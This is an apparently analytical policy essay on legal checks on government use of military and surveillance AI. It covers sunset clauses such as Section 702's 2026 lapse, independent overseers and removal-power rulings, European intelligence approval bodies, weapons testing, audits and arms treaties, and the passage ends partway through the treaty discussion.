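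*Do sunset clauses work?* (Blackbourn, 2016) examined two Australian and three British laws and concluded that their expiry dates did not help parliament hold the government to account. The American record was similar for more than a decade. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date. The renewal bill made many of the act's powers permanent and put a new sunset on only three, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Conference Report on Patriot Act Reauthorization*. In 2011, after 18 months of short extensions, Congress renewed those three for another four years. The ACLU complained that Congress had added no privacy protections.

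Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses make matters worse by helping to entrench harsh laws. Legislators who worry about such a law accept it because it is temporary. They then renew it, because they misjudged how the world would have changed by the expiry date and overlooked how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, report that Australian critics call such clauses the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad legislation through parliament.

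The best counterexample is Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records and became the legal basis for the bulk collection of phone records that Snowden exposed. It was due to expire in 2015, two years after his leak. Congress let it lapse for a day, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the deadline the dispute would have continued and the program might have survived. That seems right, although a federal appeals court had also ruled the program unlawful a month before Congress acted.

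The leak came before the deadline that forced a decision, so legislators already knew what the NSA had been doing. This is consistent with De Vries and Molloy's conclusion in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws* that sunsets can restore accountability only if a good, evidence-based review comes with them. A program of AI searches could easily reach its renewal vote without a leak or scandal, and Congress would then be voting based on the agency's own account of it.

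### How Section 702 lapsed

Every version of Section 702 has had an expiry date. Congress enacted it in 2008, after President Bush had begun similar surveillance without court approval. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the procedures they will follow, and a special surveillance court can approve them for up to a year. The government then directs American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The program had about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

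Congress renewed the law in 2012 with few changes and in January 2018 with some new privacy rules. The next renewal was harder because the FBI had misused the data. Agents had searched it for the names of January 6 suspects and of people protesting the killing of George Floyd, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026). In April 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress then renewed the law for two years with 56 changes.

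Supporters and critics disagree about what those changes achieved. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) gives the official count of searches about Americans:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

More than half of the fall came before the 2024 law, which in part wrote the FBI's own earlier reforms into statute. The sunset may still have contributed, since the FBI was reforming its conduct while its power was up for renewal. But the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI filtering tool had run searches that the bureau never counted. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told CyberScoop that most of those searches would probably have complied with the rules anyway, but conceded that nobody has the data.

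An administration that has to ask Congress to renew a power can also ask to expand it. The same renewal broadened the definition of the companies that the government can compel to help, after the surveillance court had ruled that one unnamed provider fell outside the old one. Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow the new definition later, but negotiators stripped his language from that year's defense bill.

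Section 702's new expiry date was April 20, 2026. Congress could not agree on a warrant rule, so it passed a ten-day extension that month and then a second one to June 12. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with a reputation for loyalty to him, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 turned against even a short extension. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that a procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats.

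On June 11, the House rejected a short extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it, some of them over privacy, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that good-faith negotiations could not resume until Trump reversed the Pulte appointment. Section 702 lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

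Privacy concerns alone had not ended the power in 18 years, but distrust of the particular people who would be using it finally did. A real advantage of expiry dates is that they let Congress withhold a power from officials it doesn't trust, whereas a permanent law gives the same power to every later administration.

### Why the collection continued

Agencies kept collecting after June 12 because transition rules in the 2008 law keep any existing order, authorization or directive in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, a month before the law was first due to lapse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, puts the last day of collection at March 17, 2027, so the transition rules allow nine more months of collection.

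Before the House vote, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said no court had ever tested whether collection could continue this way. His Republican counterpart, Rick Crawford, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) answers much of both concerns. The transition rules keep the legal protection in place for existing directives, and the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing one. In 2008, after Section 702's temporary predecessor had lapsed, the same court ruled that a similar rule kept the old directives binding on a company that had resisted.

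Some legislators were already looking for a replacement. On June 6, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chaired the intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking him to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways to collect intelligence on them and, "if necessary", draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. For collection inside the United States, such an order would have a weak legal basis, because without Section 702 the government generally needs a separate court order for each target. But the NSA's secret program after 2001 had relied on a similar claim of presidential power. The White House does not seem to have published such an order.

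The push to restore the law resumed after Democrats won both houses in the November midterms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the NDAA before the new Congress met. Himes also wanted the old Congress to vote, saying that if it waited until early 2027, "it's going to be a very different 702". The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA warned Congress that delay would put lives at risk. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the defense bill without a proper debate. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant rule for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

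Congress had apparently not restored Section 702 by early December, and it was still unclear whether the defense bill would do so. If the outgoing Congress renews it unchanged, supporters will have avoided the warrant rule by choosing when to vote. The effective deadline is March 17. If nobody acts before then, the agencies will have to show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, which they could not do for 350,000 targets.

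### What Section 215 lost in 2020

The USA FREEDOM Act renewed Section 215 in a narrower form and set a new expiry date, which Congress later moved to March 15, 2020. The House passed a renewal that month, but the Senate did not act in time. In May the Senate passed an amended version with 80 votes. President Trump threatened to veto it, House leaders canceled the vote on it, and Congress does not appear to have restored the power since.

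This lapse also had a carry-over, which was looser in one respect because it had no end date. The FBI could keep using Section 215 in any investigation that had begun before the expiry date, or for any offense that had begun by then. For new matters it fell back on grand jury subpoenas and an older law covering the records of a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. The NSA had already abandoned its phone-records program in 2019. Section 215 was probably never revived because the government could manage without it. Section 702 is far more important to the agencies, and five months after it lapsed, three of their most senior officials were asking Congress to bring it back.

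### When an expiry date bites

A simple formula shows what a lapse costs the government. Let v be the monthly value of the power, T the number of months the lapse lasts and c the months of carry-over. Let s be the share of the value that the agency can still get by other means, whether from another legal authority or from money and data it has kept. The loss is

v × (1 − s) × (T − c),

or zero if the lapse is shorter than the carry-over.

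In an invented example, v is 10 a month, the lapse lasts a year, and the government would lose 40 by accepting a warrant rule. With nine months of carry-over and half the value available elsewhere, it would lose only 10 × 0.5 × 3 = 15 from the lapse, so it would let the power lapse rather than accept the rule. With no carry-over and no alternative, it would lose 120, so it would accept. Lauenroth's bargaining argument therefore works only if carry-over (c) and the share of value available elsewhere (s) are small, so the drafters have three conditions to meet.

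| Condition | Section 702 in 2026 | Section 215 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | Failed: nine months | Failed: no end date for old investigations |
| No substitute authority | Mostly met: individual court orders are far too slow | Failed: older records law and subpoenas |
| Money and data end on the same date | Failed: agencies keep what they have collected | Failed: agencies keep what they have collected |

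The carry-over is the easiest of these to exploit. If court approvals last a year and survive the law, the government can get a new one shortly before the law expires and keep using the power for most of another year. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to the law saying that no approval outlasts it.

A strict expiry makes legislators afraid to let a power lapse. On the day of the House vote, EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) said that the surveillance would continue regardless, and the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee guessed the same. Members could therefore vote no without expecting the agencies to lose the surveillance immediately. If collection had been due to stop at midnight, a clean extension might well have passed. Congress might do better to apply the strict date only to the part it distrusts.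 For Section 702, it could end searches about Americans on the day the law lapses and give the foreign collection a few weeks to wind down.

### A license to search citizens' data

Suppose Congress allowed the Pentagon, for two years, to run AI models over purchased data about Americans to find people working for foreign governments. An expiry date alone would not stop the searches, because the Pentagon's agencies would still claim that they need no permission. Congress would have to forbid the searches permanently and write the two-year permission as an exception.

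The ban would have to cover substitutes by name: executive orders, searches that another agency runs on the Pentagon's behalf, and data from a foreign partner. Approvals granted under the license would end when the license does, even during an investigation. An investigator with evidence against a particular person could still ask a court for an order.

Cutting off funding would achieve little, because the searches are so cheap. Deleting the data matters more, because an agency that kept two years of location records could go on searching them secretly. The statute should therefore require the agency to delete the records on the expiry date, along with any profiles built from them, any models trained on them and any copies held by contractors. Someone outside the agency would have to verify the deletion, because otherwise nobody outside it could tell whether the records had been deleted or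 hidden.

### A license for autonomous weapons

Suppose Congress let the armed forces field, for three years, drones that find and attack vehicles within a set area without a further human decision. No American statute forbids such drones, so when the license expired, the Pentagon would be governed only by Directive 3000.09, which it can rewrite. Congress would therefore need to pass a permanent ban and make the license a temporary exception to it. The ban would have to define the drones by what they do, or officials could relabel them "semi-autonomous" and keep using them.

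The expiration date would be hard to enforce during a war. Few members of Congress would vote to take a working weapon from troops in combat, and an enemy could plan around a public date. Letting the license run until hostilities end would repeat the open-ended carry-over of Section 215, and presidents have already interpreted the word "hostilities" flexibly. A more realistic rule would let units keep the drones after the license lapses but require an operator to approve each attack. Congress might be willing to accept the resulting loss of speed. Money for further purchases and for updates to the autonomous software would stop on the day the license lapses.

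Ashton Carter, as defense secretary, called a sunset clause in a war authorization "a sensible and principled provision", according to Human Rights First (2022). The record in Britain and Australia suggests that Congress would usually renew a weapons license. But Congress could make each renewal depend on figures that the Pentagon does not now publish, such as how often the drones hit unintended targets and how often a supervising operator called off an attack.

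## Independent overseers and courts

Error rates for an autonomous drone would help Congress decide on a renewal only if someone outside the Pentagon could check them. A government can also give the decision itself to an outsider it can neither instruct nor easily dismiss, so that it needs the outsider's agreement to act. Many countries have done this with monetary policy, and economists have studied the results for decades.

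### What central banks show

A government that promises low inflation faces Kydland and Prescott's problem. Unions and firms agree on wages by guessing how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster, labor becomes cheaper, firms hire more people, and output grows for a while. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected, and suppose output exceeds its normal level by π − πᵉ. A government that dislikes inflation but wants output to be k above normal will minimize

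π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²,

where λ is the weight it puts on output. After the wage bargains it can no longer change πᵉ, so it picks the π that satisfies π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0. People can work this out in advance. They expect the inflation they will get, so πᵉ equals π and the equation reduces to π = λk. If k and λ are both 2, inflation is 4 percent and output is no higher than normal. Zero inflation would have been better for everyone, but nobody would have believed a promise of it.

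In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. If λ, the weight she puts on output, is 0.5, inflation falls to 1 percent and average output stays the same. But she will do less to soften a recession, so Rogoff did not recommend a banker who cared only about prices.

Independence stops the government from overruling an overseer. At the US Federal Reserve, the president appoints the seven governors with the Senate's consent but can dismiss them only for cause. Their 14-year terms end at different times. The Fed pays its costs from its own income, so Congress can't punish it by cutting its budget, and it is required by statute to pursue stable prices and high employment. Each of these rules on appointment, tenure, budget and mandate blocks a different way for the government to regain control.

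Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation. New Zealand, Italy and Spain, whose central banks were among the least independent, averaged between 7 and 9 percent. Growth was no lower in the countries with independent banks.

The main objection is that something else may cause both central bank independence and low inflation. Adam Posen (1993) argued that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation secures both an independent central bank and the policies that keep prices stable. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that legal independence explained little once they allowed for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation.

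Other studies suggest that independence matters when governments respect it. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored central bank laws in 72 countries. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones, where how often governments replaced the bank's governor tracked inflation more closely. Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks (2015) studied 78 countries and found that independence lowered inflation mainly in democracies, where an opposition and a free press can object to interference. Legal independence probably helps, but only if people can see the government attacking it and punish the government for it.

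### What defense lacks

Oversight of military AI has no public measure of success comparable to the inflation rate for central banks. Inflation figures come out every month, and shoppers can compare them with their own bills. If a president bullied the central bank into cutting interest rates, bond investors could react within hours. But an overseer of military AI succeeds by preventing searches and strikes, and secrecy hides most of the ones that are carried out.

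The share of requests that an overseer rejects can be a misleading measure of how well it restrains an agency. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are improper, and a lax overseer rejects ten of them. A strict overseer might deter the agency from making 40 of those improper requests and reject the other ten. Both overseers would reject about 1 percent of the requests they receive.

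Defense decisions are also more urgent. The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, while a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile. Like Rogoff's banker, an overseer who cares less than the military about operational gains will sometimes refuse something useful, and in wartime that can get people killed. Governments therefore have a better reason to keep control of targeting than of interest rates.

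### Two rulings on June 29, 2026

For-cause removal protection means that an official can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as misconduct. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

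In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to end the protection from dismissal and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court considers all of these to be uses of executive power.

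In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, five Supreme Court justices preserved the Federal Reserve's protection. Trump had tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook after Bill Pulte, a housing official whom he later made acting intelligence chief, accused her of mortgage fraud. The Court let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the accusation, if true, would justify removal, but it held that a valid cause must show unfitness for the job rather than a wish for a "more congenial" replacement.

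The history in *Cook* is a clear example of a commitment device. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress realized it "would have to tie its own hands." Alexander Hamilton later wanted private directors to run a national bank because they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies."

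The same reasoning would support an independent overseer for domestic surveillance, since a president who fears losing an election also faces short-term pressure. But the Court based the Fed's exception on its resemblance to the early national banks. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

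The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when it considers other officials. A military overseer would have trouble finding one, because the 1789 debate that the Court treats as settling the president's removal power concerned the first executive departments, including the War Department.

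### Where an AI overseer could sit

If Congress created a board inside the executive branch that could veto Pentagon searches of Americans' data, the president could almost certainly fire its members at will. Having power only over the government, and not over private companies as the FTC did, probably would not protect them, because deciding how the armed forces use their tools is closer to the president's own job than regulating companies is.

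He could also do it quickly. By July 10, 2026, Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, according to Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*

A board that only investigates and reports has a better chance of keeping its protection, although it could only expose a forbidden search, not stop it. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist" them on the president. It also cited an earlier ruling that investigating and informing can be part of Congress's own work.

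The Court did not settle how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, from being fired. A federal appeals court agreed in June 2026 to reconsider a case on this point brought by two fired immigration judges, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. Even if the judges win, an overseer who works under the defense secretary would not be very independent of the Pentagon.

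Congress could instead protect the board's role without protecting its members from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party, before an agency acts. A statute could forbid the Pentagon to search Americans' data with an AI model without such a board's approval. If the president fired the members, the board would have no quorum and could not approve searches, so none would be lawful until the Senate confirmed replacements. Federal law generally doesn't let the president fill seats on independent multimember boards with temporary appointees.

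This design discourages the president from dismissing the overseers. It also lets a hostile Senate shut down a legitimate program by refusing to confirm any overseers, and a president might argue that the design interferes with his command of the armed forces. That argument would be stronger against a board that approved weapons in wartime than against one that approved searches of citizens at home.

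The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found the Pentagon's responsible AI office mostly unstaffed, works for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the GAO can audit an AI program but can't order it to stop. It also can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

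The president still chooses the comptroller general, subject to Senate confirmation, and need not pick someone congressional leaders recommended. The 15-year term protects whoever is chosen, including someone loyal to the president. The last comptroller general's term ended in December 2025. In November 2026, senators considered Eric Ueland, a former senior official in Trump's budget office, for the post, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Nominations*.

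Presidents may also dispute which bodies belong to Congress. Shira Perlmutter runs the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, and has stayed in her job under a court order since Trump tried to fire her. In October 2026 the administration was still asking an appeals court to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. A statute creating an AI auditor for Congress should therefore let Congress appoint the auditor and give the auditor no power over private parties.

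Federal judges serve for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Courts have long issued search warrants without hearing from the suspect, and appeals courts have accepted secret approval of intelligence surveillance as a similar task. Congress could therefore have judges approve AI searches with little constitutional risk. Having them approve weapon designs would be much riskier, because judges have no comparable tradition of such work.

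### The American overseers

The existing bodies divide the useful powers among themselves.

| Overseer | Power | Access | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Can refuse or change surveillance it must approve | Mostly what the government tells it | President can't dismiss its judges |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Advises and publishes reports | Classified records on counterterrorism | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |
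| Pentagon inspector general | Investigates and recommends | Broad, but the secretary can halt some inquiries | President fired him in January 2025 |
| Pentagon operational testing office | Reports on weapons before full production | Test plans and results | Staff cut by about half in 2025 |

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, whom the chief justice picks from the ordinary federal courts. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications, so critics call it a rubber stamp. The court replied in 2013 that it had required substantive changes to about a quarter of applications over three months. Neither figure proves much, for the reason given above.

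In 2009, Judge Reggie Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned that the NSA had been checking Americans' phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard. The government had described the program to the court inaccurately for nearly three years. For about six months afterward, Walton made the NSA get approval for each search, except in emergencies. A judge can therefore supervise individual database searches, at least when there are few. However, the court has no authority over searches of data that an agency has bought.

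The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created to oversee counterterrorism programs. In 2014 it reported that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis and that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board cannot stop a program, and a search for foreign spies or protest organizers might fall outside its remit.

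In January 2025, Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican and no quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Walton ruled in May that the firings were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit suspended his decision in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It then put the appeal on hold to wait for a decision in *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

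The appeal seems to have been undecided when James (2026) took the former members' side in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* on November 13, 2026. They have a reasonable argument that a board which only reviews and advises exercises no executive power. But the statute does not explicitly require the president to have cause to fire members, and the board advises him as well as Congress. Even if they win, the government will have gone nearly two years without a fully working privacy board while its use of AI grew rapidly.

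Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, so they can find problems that a court misses. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The surveillance court had approved all four applications. The defense secretary, however, can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or operational plans if he considers this necessary for national security, though Congress must be told.

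On January 24, 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled that the firings were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors general because Trump could give notice and fire them again. The Pentagon's acting inspector general still reported in December that Hegseth, who had declined to be interviewed, had broken department policy by sharing plans for strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal.

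Congress created the operational testing office in 1983 because it doubted the services' reports on their own weapons. Major programs can't go into full production until the office has reported to Congress, although a bad report doesn't block it. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to 46. He said the cut would remove duplication, and some tests probably do overlap. But AI adds to the office's work, because a software update can make earlier test results obsolete.

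A president can dismiss or shrink every overseer in the table except the surveillance court, and that court depends on the government's own account of its actions. A stronger arrangement would give the judges their own investigator with direct access to search logs.

### European bodies that can say no in advance

Several European countries require independent approval before an intelligence agency uses its more intrusive powers.

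| Body | Members | What it approves | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's judicial commissioners | Current or former senior judges | Ministers' warrants for interception, hacking and bulk datasets | Review within three working days |
| Dutch review board (TIB) | Three people, at least two with long experience as judges | Ministers' permission for intrusive powers | Review as soon as possible after the start |
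| Germany's Independent Control Council | Six former federal judges | Foreign bulk surveillance by the intelligence service BND | One member can give provisional approval |

Since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister's warrant generally takes effect only after a commissioner approves it. The government can ask the head commissioner to reconsider a refusal, but his decision is final. The government can't normally dismiss a commissioner without a vote of both houses of Parliament, but commissioners serve three-year terms, and one who wants another term has reason not to annoy ministers.

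In Britain, an intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", meaning records about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency. The rule applies even to data the agency bought, which is the most important gap in the United States. A 2024 amendment loosened the rule for data in which people have "low or no" expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner approves a category of such data, the agency can usually add datasets to it on its own authority. The government wanted the change partly so that agencies could train AI models more easily.

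The dataset rules apply to MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, but not to the armed forces. Germany's council likewise oversees the BND, not the military's own signals units. The Dutch board covers the civilian and military intelligence services, but not other army units. In 2020 one of those units, set up as an experiment, collected online information about domestic protest movements during the pandemic without legal authority and without asking the board for permission. The newspaper *NRC* exposed the unit, and the defense minister halted its work.

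Independent approval also works only if applications are honest. In 2019, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner concluded that MI5 had been storing intercepted data unlawfully and that his fellow commissioners had approved warrants based on incorrect assurances. Some MI5 staff had known about the problem for years.

A body that often refuses requests may lose some of its power. Dutch intelligence chiefs complained that the TIB's reading of the law was too strict for fast-moving cyber operations. The government proposed a temporary law to replace some advance approvals with supervision during the operation, and the TIB's technical expert, Bert Hubert, resigned in protest in 2022. The law took effect in July 2024 for investigations of hostile states' hacking. It allows the agencies to appeal the board's refusals to a court, but it lets a second watchdog order an operation to stop. Supervision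 during an operation suits AI rather well, because nobody can list in advance every question an analyst will ask a model.

Germany created its council because a court required it. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from BND surveillance, and that the service needed court-like control by a body with its own budget and staff. A parliamentary committee elects the council's judges for 12 years, and they can't serve again, so they have no reason to please the committee in hope of another term.

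The European Court of Human Rights set minimum standards for bulk interception in two rulings on May 25, 2021. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required an independent body to approve the operation at the outset and others to supervise it and review it afterward. Britain's older system did not meet these standards because a minister authorized the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms, and analysts could use terms tied to a particular person without prior internal approval. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the Swedish system also fell short, even though a court approved surveillance in advance, partly because people had no effective review afterward.

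The judges expected protection to grow stronger as an agency moves from collecting messages to examining one person's messages. AI blurs those stages because a model can read everything at once. The court would probably apply similar principles to a model that searches stored data, but it did not decide that in these cases. The court has no police force and relies on governments to carry out its judgments.

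### Courts and old promises

Courts can also hold a government to its promises. Law (2005) argues in *The Paradox of Omnipotence* that they have to avoid two dangers. The first, which he calls undercommitment, is that nobody will believe a state that can escape every promise. The second, overcommitment, is that a state that can escape none may be stuck with promises that no longer make sense.

His best example involves a change in technology. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that states must honor the charters they grant to corporations, which encouraged investors to build turnpikes and canals. States soon wanted railroads, and the owners of the older routes could have claimed a monopoly. In 1837 the Court settled the question by ruling against the owners of a Boston toll bridge, who had sued over a competing bridge that would become free, because their charter had not explicitly promised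 a monopoly. Investors learned to demand explicit terms, and states could still make promises that people believed.

A court that read limits on military AI in this way would enforce a clear ban but interpret a vague phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the government's favor. Investors could negotiate better wording next time, but people whose records an agency searches don't negotiate the terms, so legislators have to write explicit ones for them.

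Law also points out that judges' power depends on their reputation for fair and effective judgments, which helps explain the caution in foreign affairs that Goldsmith and Levinson described.

### Searches can wait longer than targets

Two rulings by the American judge John Bates show how much the setting matters. In 2010 he dismissed a lawsuit by Anwar al-Awlaki's father, who wanted to stop the government from killing his son. Bates held that the father lacked standing and that the Constitution left such decisions to the elected branches. A year later, sitting on the surveillance court, he ruled that part of the NSA's collection was unconstitutional because it included tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA then changed its procedures.

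Advance approval works well for surveillance because an agency can usually describe in writing the data, the purpose and the people affected. If the search is urgent, it can begin at once, and a judge who later disapproves can order the results deleted. A judge can't reverse a military strike, although deleting surveillance results doesn't undo every harm either.

Judges would struggle to approve every strike in advance. After al-Awlaki's death, some senators suggested a special court for drone attacks. But a strike that is lawful at noon may be unlawful a minute later if a school bus arrives, and a judge far away would know less than the operator. Judges also could not have kept up with the number of targets US forces selected on the first day of the Iran war.

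This objection is weaker for buildings that planners choose as targets weeks ahead. An independent team could check the target lists for schools, hospitals and outdated intelligence before a war starts, when a day's delay does little harm. For moving targets, it is better to require outside approval before the military fields the weapon.

Weapons review can determine where a system may operate, what it may attack, and how often it makes mistakes. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon hits the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 trials without such an error, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those trials also have to resemble combat. Simulation can supply many of them, but an independent reviewer then has to check the simulation.

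Review can stop a bad weapon. In 1985 the Pentagon canceled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after realistic tests showed that it added little to existing defenses. An independent reviewer of AI weapons would need the power to withhold approval as well as to report. Under *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire that reviewer, so Congress would again have to require a signed approval before the military could field a weapon.

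An investigation after a strike can reveal whether the military followed the conditions. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that targeted killings are sometimes lawful, but that the army must have well-verified information, prefer arrest where feasible, and allow an independent investigation afterward. An Israeli commission later examined a 2002 bombing in Gaza that killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and more than a dozen civilians. It blamed faulty intelligence and found no crime. Its report came out in 2011, almost nine years after the attack, which is too late to deter a minister who expects to be out of office by then.

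Random audits would be faster. If a share f of engagements broke the rules and an auditor examined n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 2 percent of engagements involved violations, an auditor who could recognize them would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. Sampling also works for database searches. It fails if the agency can leave incriminating entries out of the log, so the software should record each search or attack before carrying it out and send a copy to an auditor whose records the agency cannot alter.

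## Treaties and joint declarations

A treaty involves other governments in restraining a state's use of military AI. Unlike judges, auditors and legislators, these governments are not part of the state, so it cannot dismiss or overrule them.

### What other states add

No higher authority enforces treaties. Scott and Stephan (2006), in *The Limits of Leviathan*, compare international law to private contracts and argue that repeat dealings, reputation and reciprocity are the main ways both are enforced. Under reciprocity, for example, if one state fields a forbidden weapon, the others can field it too.

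An invented example shows when that threat is enough. Suppose two rivals have agreed not to field an autonomous weapon. Each year, a state gets c if both keep the agreement, t if it cheats while its rival complies, and d if both field the weapon. Let δ be how much it values next year compared with this one. If the rival takes n years to discover the cheating and then fields the weapon for good, keeping the agreement pays as long as

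δⁿ ≥ (t − c) / (t − d).

If c is 3, t is 5 and d is 1, the right side is 0.5. A patient government, with a δ of 0.9, will comply if its rival would detect cheating within six years, but not if detection would take seven. A government that expects a war soon cares less about later years. With a δ of 0.6, it will comply only if its rival would detect cheating within a year.

A treaty also has a text that no party can rewrite alone. In 1985, the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defenses against nuclear missiles, allowed tests of space-based systems that earlier administrations had thought it banned. The Soviet Union and many U.S. senators rejected the new reading, since the Senate had approved the treaty under the old one. Congress restricted funding for the tests, and the Clinton administration returned to the old reading in 1993.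 By contrast, when government lawyers narrowed the assassination ban, no foreign government had a treaty right to object.

Most arms treaties require a state to give notice, usually between three months and a year, before it withdraws. Notice shortens the period in which the withdrawing state has the weapon and its rivals don't, so the state gains less by withdrawing openly than it would by cheating.

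In the United States, leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. Joining requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from several treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2020, President Trump left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice required by statute. His lawyers considered that requirement unconstitutional. A president who wants to escape a limit may therefore find a treaty easier to end than a statute, unless he fears how other countries will respond.

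### Do treaties change behavior?

States comply with most of the treaties they join, but they may join mainly the ones they would have obeyed anyway. Political scientists have debated this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) charter. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Members can put off accepting it for decades, so researchers can compare those that have accepted it with those that haven't.

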